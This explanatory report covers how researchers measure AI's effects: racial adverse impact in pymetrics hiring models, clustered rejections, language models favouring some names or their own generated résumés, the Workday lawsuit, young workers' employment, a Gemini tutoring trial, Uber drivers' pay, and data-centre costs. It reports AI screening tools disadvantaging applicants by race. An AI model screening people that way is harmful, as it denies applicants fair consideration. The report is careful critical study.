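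## How is unequal treatment measured across millions of decisions?

To find out whether an employer treats applicants of one race worse than others, researchers have to compare what happened to many applicants, because one rejection doesn't reveal a pattern. Employers rarely release the records they need, so researchers have mostly relied on invented applications, a single employer's files or software they could test from outside.

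*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applications. It supplied the records under a contract that allowed it to remove confidential information from the paper but not to veto the findings.

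Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

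The average position attracted 2,404 applications, and pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count these applicants as rejected because recruiters with so many applications are unlikely to look at them. The researchers could not see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

### The four-fifths rule

American regulators look for discrimination in hiring by comparing selection rates. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under federal guidance, a hiring procedure has an adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8, which people call the four-fifths rule, and the difference is also statistically significant. A z-test checks for significance:

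z = (s₂ − s₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the group in question, s₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the group with the highest selection rate, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. When two groups have the same underlying chance of selection, a gap at least this large in either direction appears about 5% of the time.

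Suppose a model recommends 20 of 200 Black applicants (10%) and 100 of 500 white applicants (20%). The impact ratio is 0.5 and z is about 3.2, so the model has an adverse impact. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.5 but z would be only 1.0, and an auditor couldn't rule out chance.

Testing many positions also produces false alarms. If an auditor tested 1,000 positions in which two groups had equal chances, about 50 would show a gap significant at the 5% level by luck. Bommasani and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The correction uses each position's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

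An auditor lists the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value within its limit, and counts it and all the smaller ones as significant. With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the first three are significant. The fourth would have been significant in a single test with a limit of 0.05, but here it exceeds its limit of 0.04.

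### Why the pooled figures looked fair

Researchers at pymetrics had previously combined the company's recommendations across all positions and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they did this. The impact ratio for Black applicants was about 0.90, comfortably above 0.8. But the guidance was written for judging one employer's selection for one job, and pooling can hide large gaps. The figures below are invented:

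| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.5 |
| Position B | 160 of 400 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.5 |
| Both positions | 180 of 600 (30%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 1.0 |

In each position, the model recommends Black applicants half as often as white applicants. The pooled rates are equal because most Black applicants applied for position B, where the model recommends far more people. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study for general readers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

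Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, wherever enough applicants had reported their race:

| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Positions tested | 877 | 748 | 883 | 772 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 0.5% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 0.8% | 1.6% | 14.7% | 25.9% |

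The 10.6% for Black applicants represents 82 positions. Without the correction for multiple tests, it would be 136 positions, or 17.6%. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much in practice, because a regulator can investigate a single employer. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed this stage.

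Gender gaps were much rarer, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. That figure is partly a result of the method, because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate among them, which lowers the other groups' impact ratios.

These gaps arose even though the games did not ask for names or other obvious signs of race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. One possible reason is that a model can pass a fairness check on the data used to build it and still produce a gap among the people who apply. Bommasani and colleagues did not see enough of the development process to tell whether this happened.

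Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove an employer broke the law. The employer may have a legitimate business reason for the test, and there may be no alternative that works as well and has less adverse impact. The Stanford HAI summary says the system "discriminated" in these positions, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

Testing each position separately also leaves out some applicants, because more than half of the positions had too few applicants with a recorded race to test for adverse impact against Black people. Pooling would include these applicants, so an auditor has good reason to report both pooled and separate results. Official guidance for the hiring-tool audits that New York City requires appears to ask only for pooled data.

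Around 60% of applicants had no recorded race, in some cases because the employer did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. They very likely undercounted the people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differ from those who didn't. The data also covers hiring around the world, and the most common city was London, so for many positions the four-fifths rule is only a convenient benchmark.

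### When every application fails

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Researchers worry that it leads to systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. Impact ratios can't detect this, because a model could reject the same people everywhere while selecting every race at the same rate.

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that pymetrics used for more than one employer. Someone who applied to two employers sharing a model would get the same score twice, but few people did. More often, different models scored the same game results. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and 12 of the games were the same for every position. If someone played badly because of a headache, those results could be used in all their pymetrics applications for the next eleven months.

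To find out whether rejections cluster, researchers need to know how many people would fail everywhere if the decisions were independent. The probability that k independent decisions all go against an applicant is:

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

where each s is the share of applicants whom pymetrics recommended for that position. If every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, an applicant would fail at all ten with probability 0.418¹⁰, or about 0.016%. In the data, 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed at all of them.

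That comparison exaggerates the difference, because some people apply mainly to positions that reject most applicants. If ten positions each rejected 70% of applicants independently, 2.8% of the people who applied to all ten would be rejected by every one. The paper's own baseline avoids this error by using the actual rejection rates of the positions each person chose, then averaging the results over all applicants. The observed rate of systemic rejection was still significantly higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

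The 4% figure is based on only 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 21 of whom were recommended for none of them. The evidence from people who made fewer applications is stronger. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% expected if each application independently faced the average rejection rate. The study can't measure clustering for the 84% of applicants who applied to only one position through pymetrics.

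### Would separate employers have agreed anyway?

Rejections can cluster without any shared software. Some applicants are better qualified than others, and employers who judge them separately will often agree. Suppose one applicant in ten has a 91% chance of rejection at every position, while the rest have a chance of about 36%. The average is then close to the real one. Even if every decision is otherwise independent, the proportion who fail at ten positions is:

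0.1 × 0.91¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.36¹⁰ ≈ 0.039

This is almost exactly the 4% that Bommasani and colleagues observed. Their baseline would not predict this figure, because it uses the rejection rate for each position and ignores differences between applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues try to address this with data from an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani's team grouped résumés that shared a name and certain other characteristics, and treated each group as one applicant. The proportion of these applicants who never heard back was close to the independence baseline. The team concludes that the clustering in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single provider.

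The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little difference in quality to agree about. Even if real employers shared the same view of a good applicant, their responses would still look independent in this experiment.

Bommasani and colleagues mention that the résumés were equally appealing when they explain how they grouped them. They don't include this in their list of differences between the datasets, which covers job types, countries and how often applicants succeeded, among others. They do acknowledge in their limitations that they had no separate measure of applicant quality, and that this affects their finding about clustering but not the one about adverse impact.

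The study shows that rejections clustered and describes a plausible way shared game results could cause this. It doesn't show how much of the clustering would disappear if each employer used a different vendor. A better test would compare applications from people who played the games again after 330 days. If two applications from the same person had the same outcome much more often when they used the same set of results than when they used different sets, the reuse of results would explain part of the clustering, although people's abilities can also change in a year.

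### How many applications are enough?

With software, researchers can find out what would have happened if someone had applied elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 applicants. Even the least successful was recommended by 52 models, or about 11%. If that person applied to ten positions with randomly chosen models, they would be rejected from all ten about a third of the time.

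Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each applicant, they listed the models that person had faced, then added every model that shared at least one applicant with any of those. This increased the average list from 1.23 models to 145. They then drew models at random from each list. Applicants had to face 25 models before the rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1%, compared with ten under the independence baseline.

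The same doubt applies to this gap, because differences in ability would also increase the number of applications needed. The simulation is more useful as practical information, since it shows that a person screened out of five pymetrics positions still has a chance at others but needs to apply more widely than the average rejection rate suggests. The employer may still reject an applicant whom pymetrics recommends.

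### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without jobs?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, argues that people shut out by a monoculture could reasonably object to it if an easy alternative would spread rejection more evenly. Employers could, for example, add some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs.

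Suppose Alice, Ben and Carla apply to two firms that will each hire one person. Both firms use the same algorithm, which ranks Alice first, Ben second and Carla third. The first firm hires Alice, so the second hires Ben. If the firms used different algorithms, they might leave out Ben instead of Carla, but one person would still go without a job. When every ranking is equally likely, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

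Critics can respond that a monoculture rejects the same person year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm accounts for new experience and qualifications, and that separate algorithms can also keep excluding one person. If one firm ranks the applicants Alice, Ben, Carla and the other ranks them Carla, Ben, Alice, the firms hire Alice and Carla. If both rankings reverse the next year, Ben is rejected again.

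The main disagreement is about what counts as exclusion. Creel thinks it matters whether a human considers an application. Hedden and Raghavan think human consideration is worth little unless it changes who gets a job. They accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement, but point out that many applicants never learn that they passed the first stage. The pymetrics data covers only recommendations, so it can't show that monoculture left more people unemployed.

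Hedden and Raghavan's argument works well against the claim that monoculture raises unemployment. It is less convincing on whether the same people stay unemployed for longer, which they say may or may not happen. This matters because long unemployment can damage a person's health and finances. Their model also assumes that firms rank every candidate. In practice, applicants apply to a few firms, and firms may compete for the same few people and fail to fill a post.

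Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously. One is that firms with separate algorithms collectively have more information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired better people when each made its own estimate of a candidate's ability than when all relied on one estimate. Firms did best when a single algorithm averaged all their estimates, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical.

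The other objection is that a shared algorithm may never correct its mistakes. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform scroll past someone's profile, the platform may stop showing it, and nobody learns that the person would have been good at the job. With several independent algorithms, the person is more likely to get a chance through at least one of them. Hedden and Raghavan call this perhaps the most compelling objection, though they note that large platforms already experiment with showing lower-ranked results.

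An advantage of monoculture is that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. In the pymetrics study, for example, one company's records covered 156 employers.

### Language models that read résumés

The pymetrics records end in December 2022, just as ChatGPT was becoming popular, and none of the models in them processed résumés. Evidence about language models comes mostly from experiments that change only the name on a résumé. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington used three open models to rank real résumés with invented names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests.

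A 2025 experiment by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found gaps in the opposite direction. When they added realistic details to the instructions, such as a description of the company and a demand to be selective, several leading models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. The two experiments show that a result for one model and one set of instructions is weak evidence about another, but they do not show a trend, because they used different kinds of model and different tasks.

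Language models may also disadvantage people whom discrimination law doesn't protect. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang reported in 2025 that models favor résumés they generated. In their simulations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

Buying from different vendors may not make decisions independent either. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. All of these studies tested models rather than deployed systems. Nobody has published records from language-model screening comparable to those from pymetrics, so it is unclear how often these gaps occur in real hiring.

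### The case against Workday

An American lawsuit may settle who is legally responsible for such gaps. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to thousands of employers. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and was rejected every time. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that some rejections allegedly came within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

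The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which concerns a practice's effects rather than its purpose. In May 2025 the judge also let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination claim, because everyone in the group could use the same evidence about whether Workday's system disadvantages older people (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The standard of proof at this stage was low, and the judge did not decide whether any discrimination had occurred.

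In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law, including claims by people who lived and applied outside the state. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the ruling means a software company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

The federal government has become less supportive of such claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, backed Mobley earlier in the case, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency cited guidance on AI and adverse impact that no longer exists. A 2025 executive order also called disparate-impact liability into question.

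In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this in November and also asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of these people. It also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature, which 112 employers had done and nearly 500 had not.

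Mobley's long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who made 100 applications would get no offers. Such people would be easy to find among millions of applicants, even if the software were fair. To show adverse impact, the plaintiffs need to compare rates for different groups.

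This may be difficult for the age claim. Workday says the records it handed over contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age. An auditor could estimate ages from graduation dates, as another court suggested for identifying members of a similar group, but this would misclassify people who graduated later in life.

Workday also argues that its role can only be judged job by job, because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. The pymetrics findings could help either side. They show that pooled figures can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, which supports checking results for each job as well as a vendor's averages. But they show that the impact can vary a lot between jobs, which makes it harder to treat millions of applicants as one group. The complaint alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics assessments, although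 the three disputed features listed in Workday's November filing are different products. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

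## Who gains and who loses across the economy?

An auditor can compare the applicants a hiring model recommends with those it rejects. But if a firm gives its junior analysts' work to a chatbot and never advertises the next vacancy, there are no applications to compare, and nobody can name who would have got the job. Economists study such losses by comparing groups and estimating what would have happened to each one without AI. They call this unobserved alternative the counterfactual, and they disagree mostly about how to estimate it.

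### Payrolls and the jobs AI could do

Researchers often begin by scoring each occupation for its exposure to AI. One widely used score, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, is based on the tasks in a job. A task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and four count fully and two count half, it scores 0.5. An occupation can have a high score even if no employer uses AI for that work.

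*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) joins these scores to records from ADP, an American payroll company. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure and measures how employment has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 110 young people who would be in exposed jobs if the groups had kept pace, there are 89, a shortfall of 19%:

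1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. This was because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, not because more young workers left. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so the payroll data show no sign of general job loss.

The losses for young workers were concentrated in occupations where, judging by a sample of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Where people more often used Claude to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did slightly better.

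### What else changed after 2022?

Difference-in-differences compares how two groups change over time. The estimate is causal only if exposed and less exposed occupations would have grown at the same rate without AI, and if AI doesn't affect employment in the less exposed group. Suppose 100 young people work in offices and 100 work in shops, and five office workers move to shops because AI has taken over their tasks. The office group is now almost 10% smaller than the shop group (95 people against 105), although only 5% of the office workers moved and everyone still has a job.

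Employment in exposed occupations was already following a different trend before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to the end of the pandemic boom, but relative employment kept falling for more than three years after it had returned to its earlier level.

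They also adjust for other differences between occupations. The estimates below compare employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups, at firms with records going back to 2018. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
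| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, employers may have become less willing to hire them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the adjusted figure is a better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI is especially good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because graduates make up at most 35% of workers in each occupation in the least exposed group.

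The gap is also smaller in a national survey, the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll sample and 2 in the survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but differ widely on education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Even so, the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates.

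### Remote work and earlier recessions

People can do many of the jobs exposed to AI from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, find a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings on exposure to AI and on exposure to remote work. They analyse 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Managers may find it harder to supervise and train beginners remotely, which would give them a reason to hire fewer beginners.

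When AI exposure and remote-work exposure are analysed separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often disappears. They also find that firms and regions where employers advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. This is stronger evidence than an exposure score because it measures what employers did.

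Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same remote-work measure, and their gap barely shrank, as the table above shows. They then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. The two teams define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by position and work history. It would help if each team applied both definitions to its own data.

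Timing can also help separate the causes. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that hiring of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that their employment fell by 12% over the next ten quarters. It estimates that interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. The timing of the hiring drop fits an effect of ChatGPT, but the drop came suspiciously fast, since few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. Lambert and Schindler make a similar point about studies that treat November 2022 as the start of AI adoption.

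The pattern has also occurred without generative AI. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculate how much young workers' employment fell in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtract the same figure for older workers. They find a relative decline of about 16% by the end of 2025, and declines of 15% to 18% in the same industries after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but their employment has not clearly fallen this time. Beginners in office jobs are evidently vulnerable whenever firms cut back on hiring, so the recent decline isn't by itself a sign of AI's effects, though AI may be one of the causes.

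### Did the firms that adopted AI hire fewer people?

A more direct test is to compare employers that use AI with those that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism and software development, to government records of jobs and pay. Early-career employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark as well, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. The study also rules out average effects above 2% on the earnings or hours of workers who used chatbots.

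The earnings of chatbot users who moved to a new occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, though these users were too few to affect the average. However, people who were already ambitious may have been more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

The comparison shows AI's effect only if adopters and non-adopters were following the same trend beforehand. If growing firms adopt AI first, their growth could hide jobs lost to it. If employers without chatbots also stop hiring because they expect to need fewer people, the comparison won't capture that either. The Danish records end in December 2024, when AI models were much less capable, and the American gap has widened a lot since then.

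*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses more recent American data and found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to find work as an analyst and takes a job in a café is not unemployed. Young Americans probably now have a harder time entering exposed occupations, and AI could account for anything from very little to most of that difficulty.

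### When the average rises and most people lose

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems because chance decides who gets the technology. But their main result is usually an average. Suppose an AI tutor raises the marks of three students in a class of ten by 12 points each and lowers the marks of the other seven by 2. The average rises by 2.2 points:

(3 × 12 − 7 × 2) / 10 = 2.2

A headteacher who saw only the average would buy the tutor, although it made seven of the ten students in the class worse off. A trial can't identify those seven, because nobody can observe the same student both with and without the tutor. But researchers can compare groups they define before the trial, such as students with high and low initial scores.

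Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the classes within each school and grade to use the Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, and students worked in pairs on a shared device. An outside company wrote and ran the tests. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

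Students who started out stronger gained more. For each standard deviation of initial skill, the effect grew by 0.195. If the average student gained 0.26, then the approximate effect for a student whose initial score was z standard deviations above the average is:

Effect = 0.26 + 0.195z

A student one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below it would gain about 0.06. The formula gives a loss for students more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average, or roughly one in ten. That is weak evidence of harm, since the formula assumes a straight line and few students are at the extremes. But the trial shows that the tutor probably widened the gap between strong and weak students. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this and suspect that weaker students struggled with motivation, reading or using the devices.

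A randomised result is causal if the groups differ only by chance and students don't leave one group for reasons connected with the tutor. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 students remained at the end, and the panel with complete records had 1,423. If more struggling students had left the tutored classes than the other classes, the tutor would look better than it was. The trial also did not randomly assign mathematical ability. The stronger students may have gained more because they read better, in which case a tutor that talked might help weaker students catch up. The trial tested new devices and lesson plans along with Gemini, so it can't show how much Gemini contributed.

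### What Uber's drivers found in their own records

Companies seldom run and publish such trials on pay, so some workers collect the evidence themselves. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each British fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it began calculating the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and stopped showing drivers the fare. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) draws on data from 258 drivers who used their right to a copy of their personal data. Their files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

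Uber had said its share remained stable, and on average it did, with drivers still receiving a mean of 75% of the fare per trip. But the median was 71%, and only 46% of drivers kept an average of 75% or more. Uber also took a larger share of expensive trips, which an average of percentages doesn't show. For example, a driver who receives £9 of a £10 fare and £24 of a £40 fare gets 90% of one and 60% of the other, a mean of 75%. But the driver's total is £33 out of £50, which is only 66%.

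Binns and colleagues looked at 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, with 93 earning less and 21 earning more. These figures count the time drivers spend waiting for a job, as a British employment tribunal said they should. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. Across all drivers from 2020 to 2024, hourly pay averaged £29.46 by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's.

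The records establish how Uber split the fares, but the reason hourly pay fell is less clear. Comparing pay before and after the new prices can show their effect only if nothing else that affected pay changed at the same time. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently recruited thousands of new drivers, which would have lengthened waiting times under any pricing system. Uber introduced the new prices in London first, so a later study could compare London's drivers with those still on the old system. The volunteers may also have had more complaints than most of Uber's 100,000 British drivers.

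American drivers are gathering records too. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) built a tool called FairFare with a drivers' union in Colorado. The journal version of their study, *FairFare* (2026), covers more than 76,000 trips by 45 drivers. Union organisers said the results helped them influence state policy.

A platform's share of fares and its drivers' pay per trip can both rise if fares rise enough. For example, if a fare rises from $20 to $25 while the driver's share falls from 68% to 58%, the driver's pay rises from $13.60 to $14.50. NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), a report by a workers' rights group, puts Uber's share of American fares at 42%, up from 32% before it changed its pricing. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* reports that drivers' gross pay per trip reached a record national average of $15.78, 7.6% more than a year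 earlier. Neither report's figure accounts for waiting time or fuel, so neither shows whether drivers are better off.

### Savings that become someone else's work

An organisation can also appear to save money by passing work to people whose time it doesn't pay for. Thorpe's benefits office has two caseworkers, while Marley's has ten. If a caseworker costs £35,000 a year, Thorpe saves £280,000 a year compared with Marley. But Thorpe's honest claimants now have to gather documents and appeal. Suppose the 150 who win their appeals spend 40 hours each and the 200 who give up spend 15 hours each, for a total of 9,000 hours. Each appeal also costs the tribunal £600.

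| Item | Who gains or pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fewer caseworkers | Benefits office | +£280,000 |
| 9,000 hours of claimants' time, at £12 an hour | Claimants | −£108,000 |
| 150 appeals | Tribunal | −£90,000 |
| Total | Everyone | +£82,000 |

The true saving is less than a third of what the office would report. It disappears if an hour of a claimant's time is worth more than about £21. An analyst should therefore publish the hours as well as the money, so readers can choose their own value for an hour.

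The office's accounts would show a much larger figure, because the office pays out £1.2 million less a year if each of the 200 households that gave up was entitled to £6,000 a year. The total above leaves this money out because it moved from poor households to the public budget, but any account of who gained and who lost should include it.

Measuring this burden requires data that benefits offices rarely collect. Tribunals can record how long appeals take, and researchers can ask a random sample of flagged claimants how many hours they spent, what they borrowed and whether they fell behind on rent. The sample must include people who gave up, because a survey of appellants alone would miss 3,000 of the 9,000 hours. A town could estimate how much of the burden the model caused by introducing it in randomly chosen districts first and comparing them with the rest.

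The Paperwork Reduction Act offers a precedent for counting the public's time, since it requires American federal agencies to estimate how many hours people spend on their forms. However, the Act exempts investigations of particular people, so it would often leave out the hours someone spends answering an accusation of fraud. Hours also don't measure fear or shame, which the public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan count among the burdens of dealing with the state.

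### Who pays for data centres?

Data centres impose some of AI's costs on people who may never use it. PJM, which runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to make sure there will be enough power. Customers ultimately pay for these auctions, so a household in Ohio may pay more because of a data centre in Virginia. PJM's independent monitor recalculated three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025 without data centres' demand. It estimates that existing and planned data centres accounted for $23.1 billion of the auctions' cost, or about half the total.

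Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that average electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more sales shared the fixed costs of the grid. Whether higher demand raises bills depends on spare capacity and on how regulators divide the cost of new power lines.

Local gains are also uneven. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical large data centre employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction but only about 50 once it is running. The county may collect a lot of tax from it, while the nearest residents live with the noise. Averaging gains and losses over the whole county would hide this difference, so researchers need to compare households by distance from the site.

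## How can power over AI, and through AI, be measured?

People who live beside a data centre can lose out from it without being consulted. Figures on noise and electricity bills show the loss, but not who made the decision or whether the residents could have stopped it. To find that out, researchers have to study power. Some measure power over AI, such as control of the chips and models that other organisations need. Others measure power through AI, such as the influence of a feed or chatbot on its users.

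### Three views of power

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as one actor's ability to get another to do something the other would not have done otherwise. Thorpe's benefits office has power over a claimant in this sense, because it can stop the rent money until the claimant finds old payslips. Dahl expressed the amount of power that A has over B as a difference between two probabilities:

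Amount of power = P(B does it, if A acts) − P(B does it, if A doesn't act)

Suppose 70% of claimants send in payslips after the office stops their payments, and 5% would have sent them anyway. The office's power over this action is then 0.65, the difference between the two. The 5% is a counterfactual, so it can't be observed directly, and the same difficulty arises in measuring AI's effect on jobs.

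Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that powerful people can also keep a matter from coming up for decision. Thorpe's council might argue every year about whether the threshold should be 80 or 85 without ever discussing whether to score claimants at all. The minutes would record the debate but not the office's most important success, which was keeping that question off the agenda. In 1974 Steven Lukes added that power can shape what people want. Claimants who have come to believe that poor people should expect suspicion may never think of complaining.

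Open conflict is the easiest of these to study because it leaves records. A researcher could look for control of the agenda by comparing what claimants raise in interviews with what the council discusses. Evidence for Lukes's kind of power is much harder to get, since a contented person may be free of influence or completely under it. Critics also worry that researchers who claim to know what people would "really" want are substituting their own values.

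### A design for an index

In 2025 a team from Carnegie Mellon University, the Australian National University and Data & Society proposed an AI Power Disparity Index, which would track how power shifts between technology companies, governments, academia and civil society. Because power is a relationship, the index would describe the power each group has over each of the others. A company has power over universities that rent its computers, for example, and universities have some power over the company because they train its future staff.

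The index takes most of its dimensions from Dahl. The table below applies them to a company and the university researchers who depend on its models. The indicators are only examples, because the proposal leaves the final choice to experts.

| Dimension | What it describes | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the company could use | Its share of the computing power available for AI research |
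| Means | How it uses them | Grants it awards, and accounts it closes |
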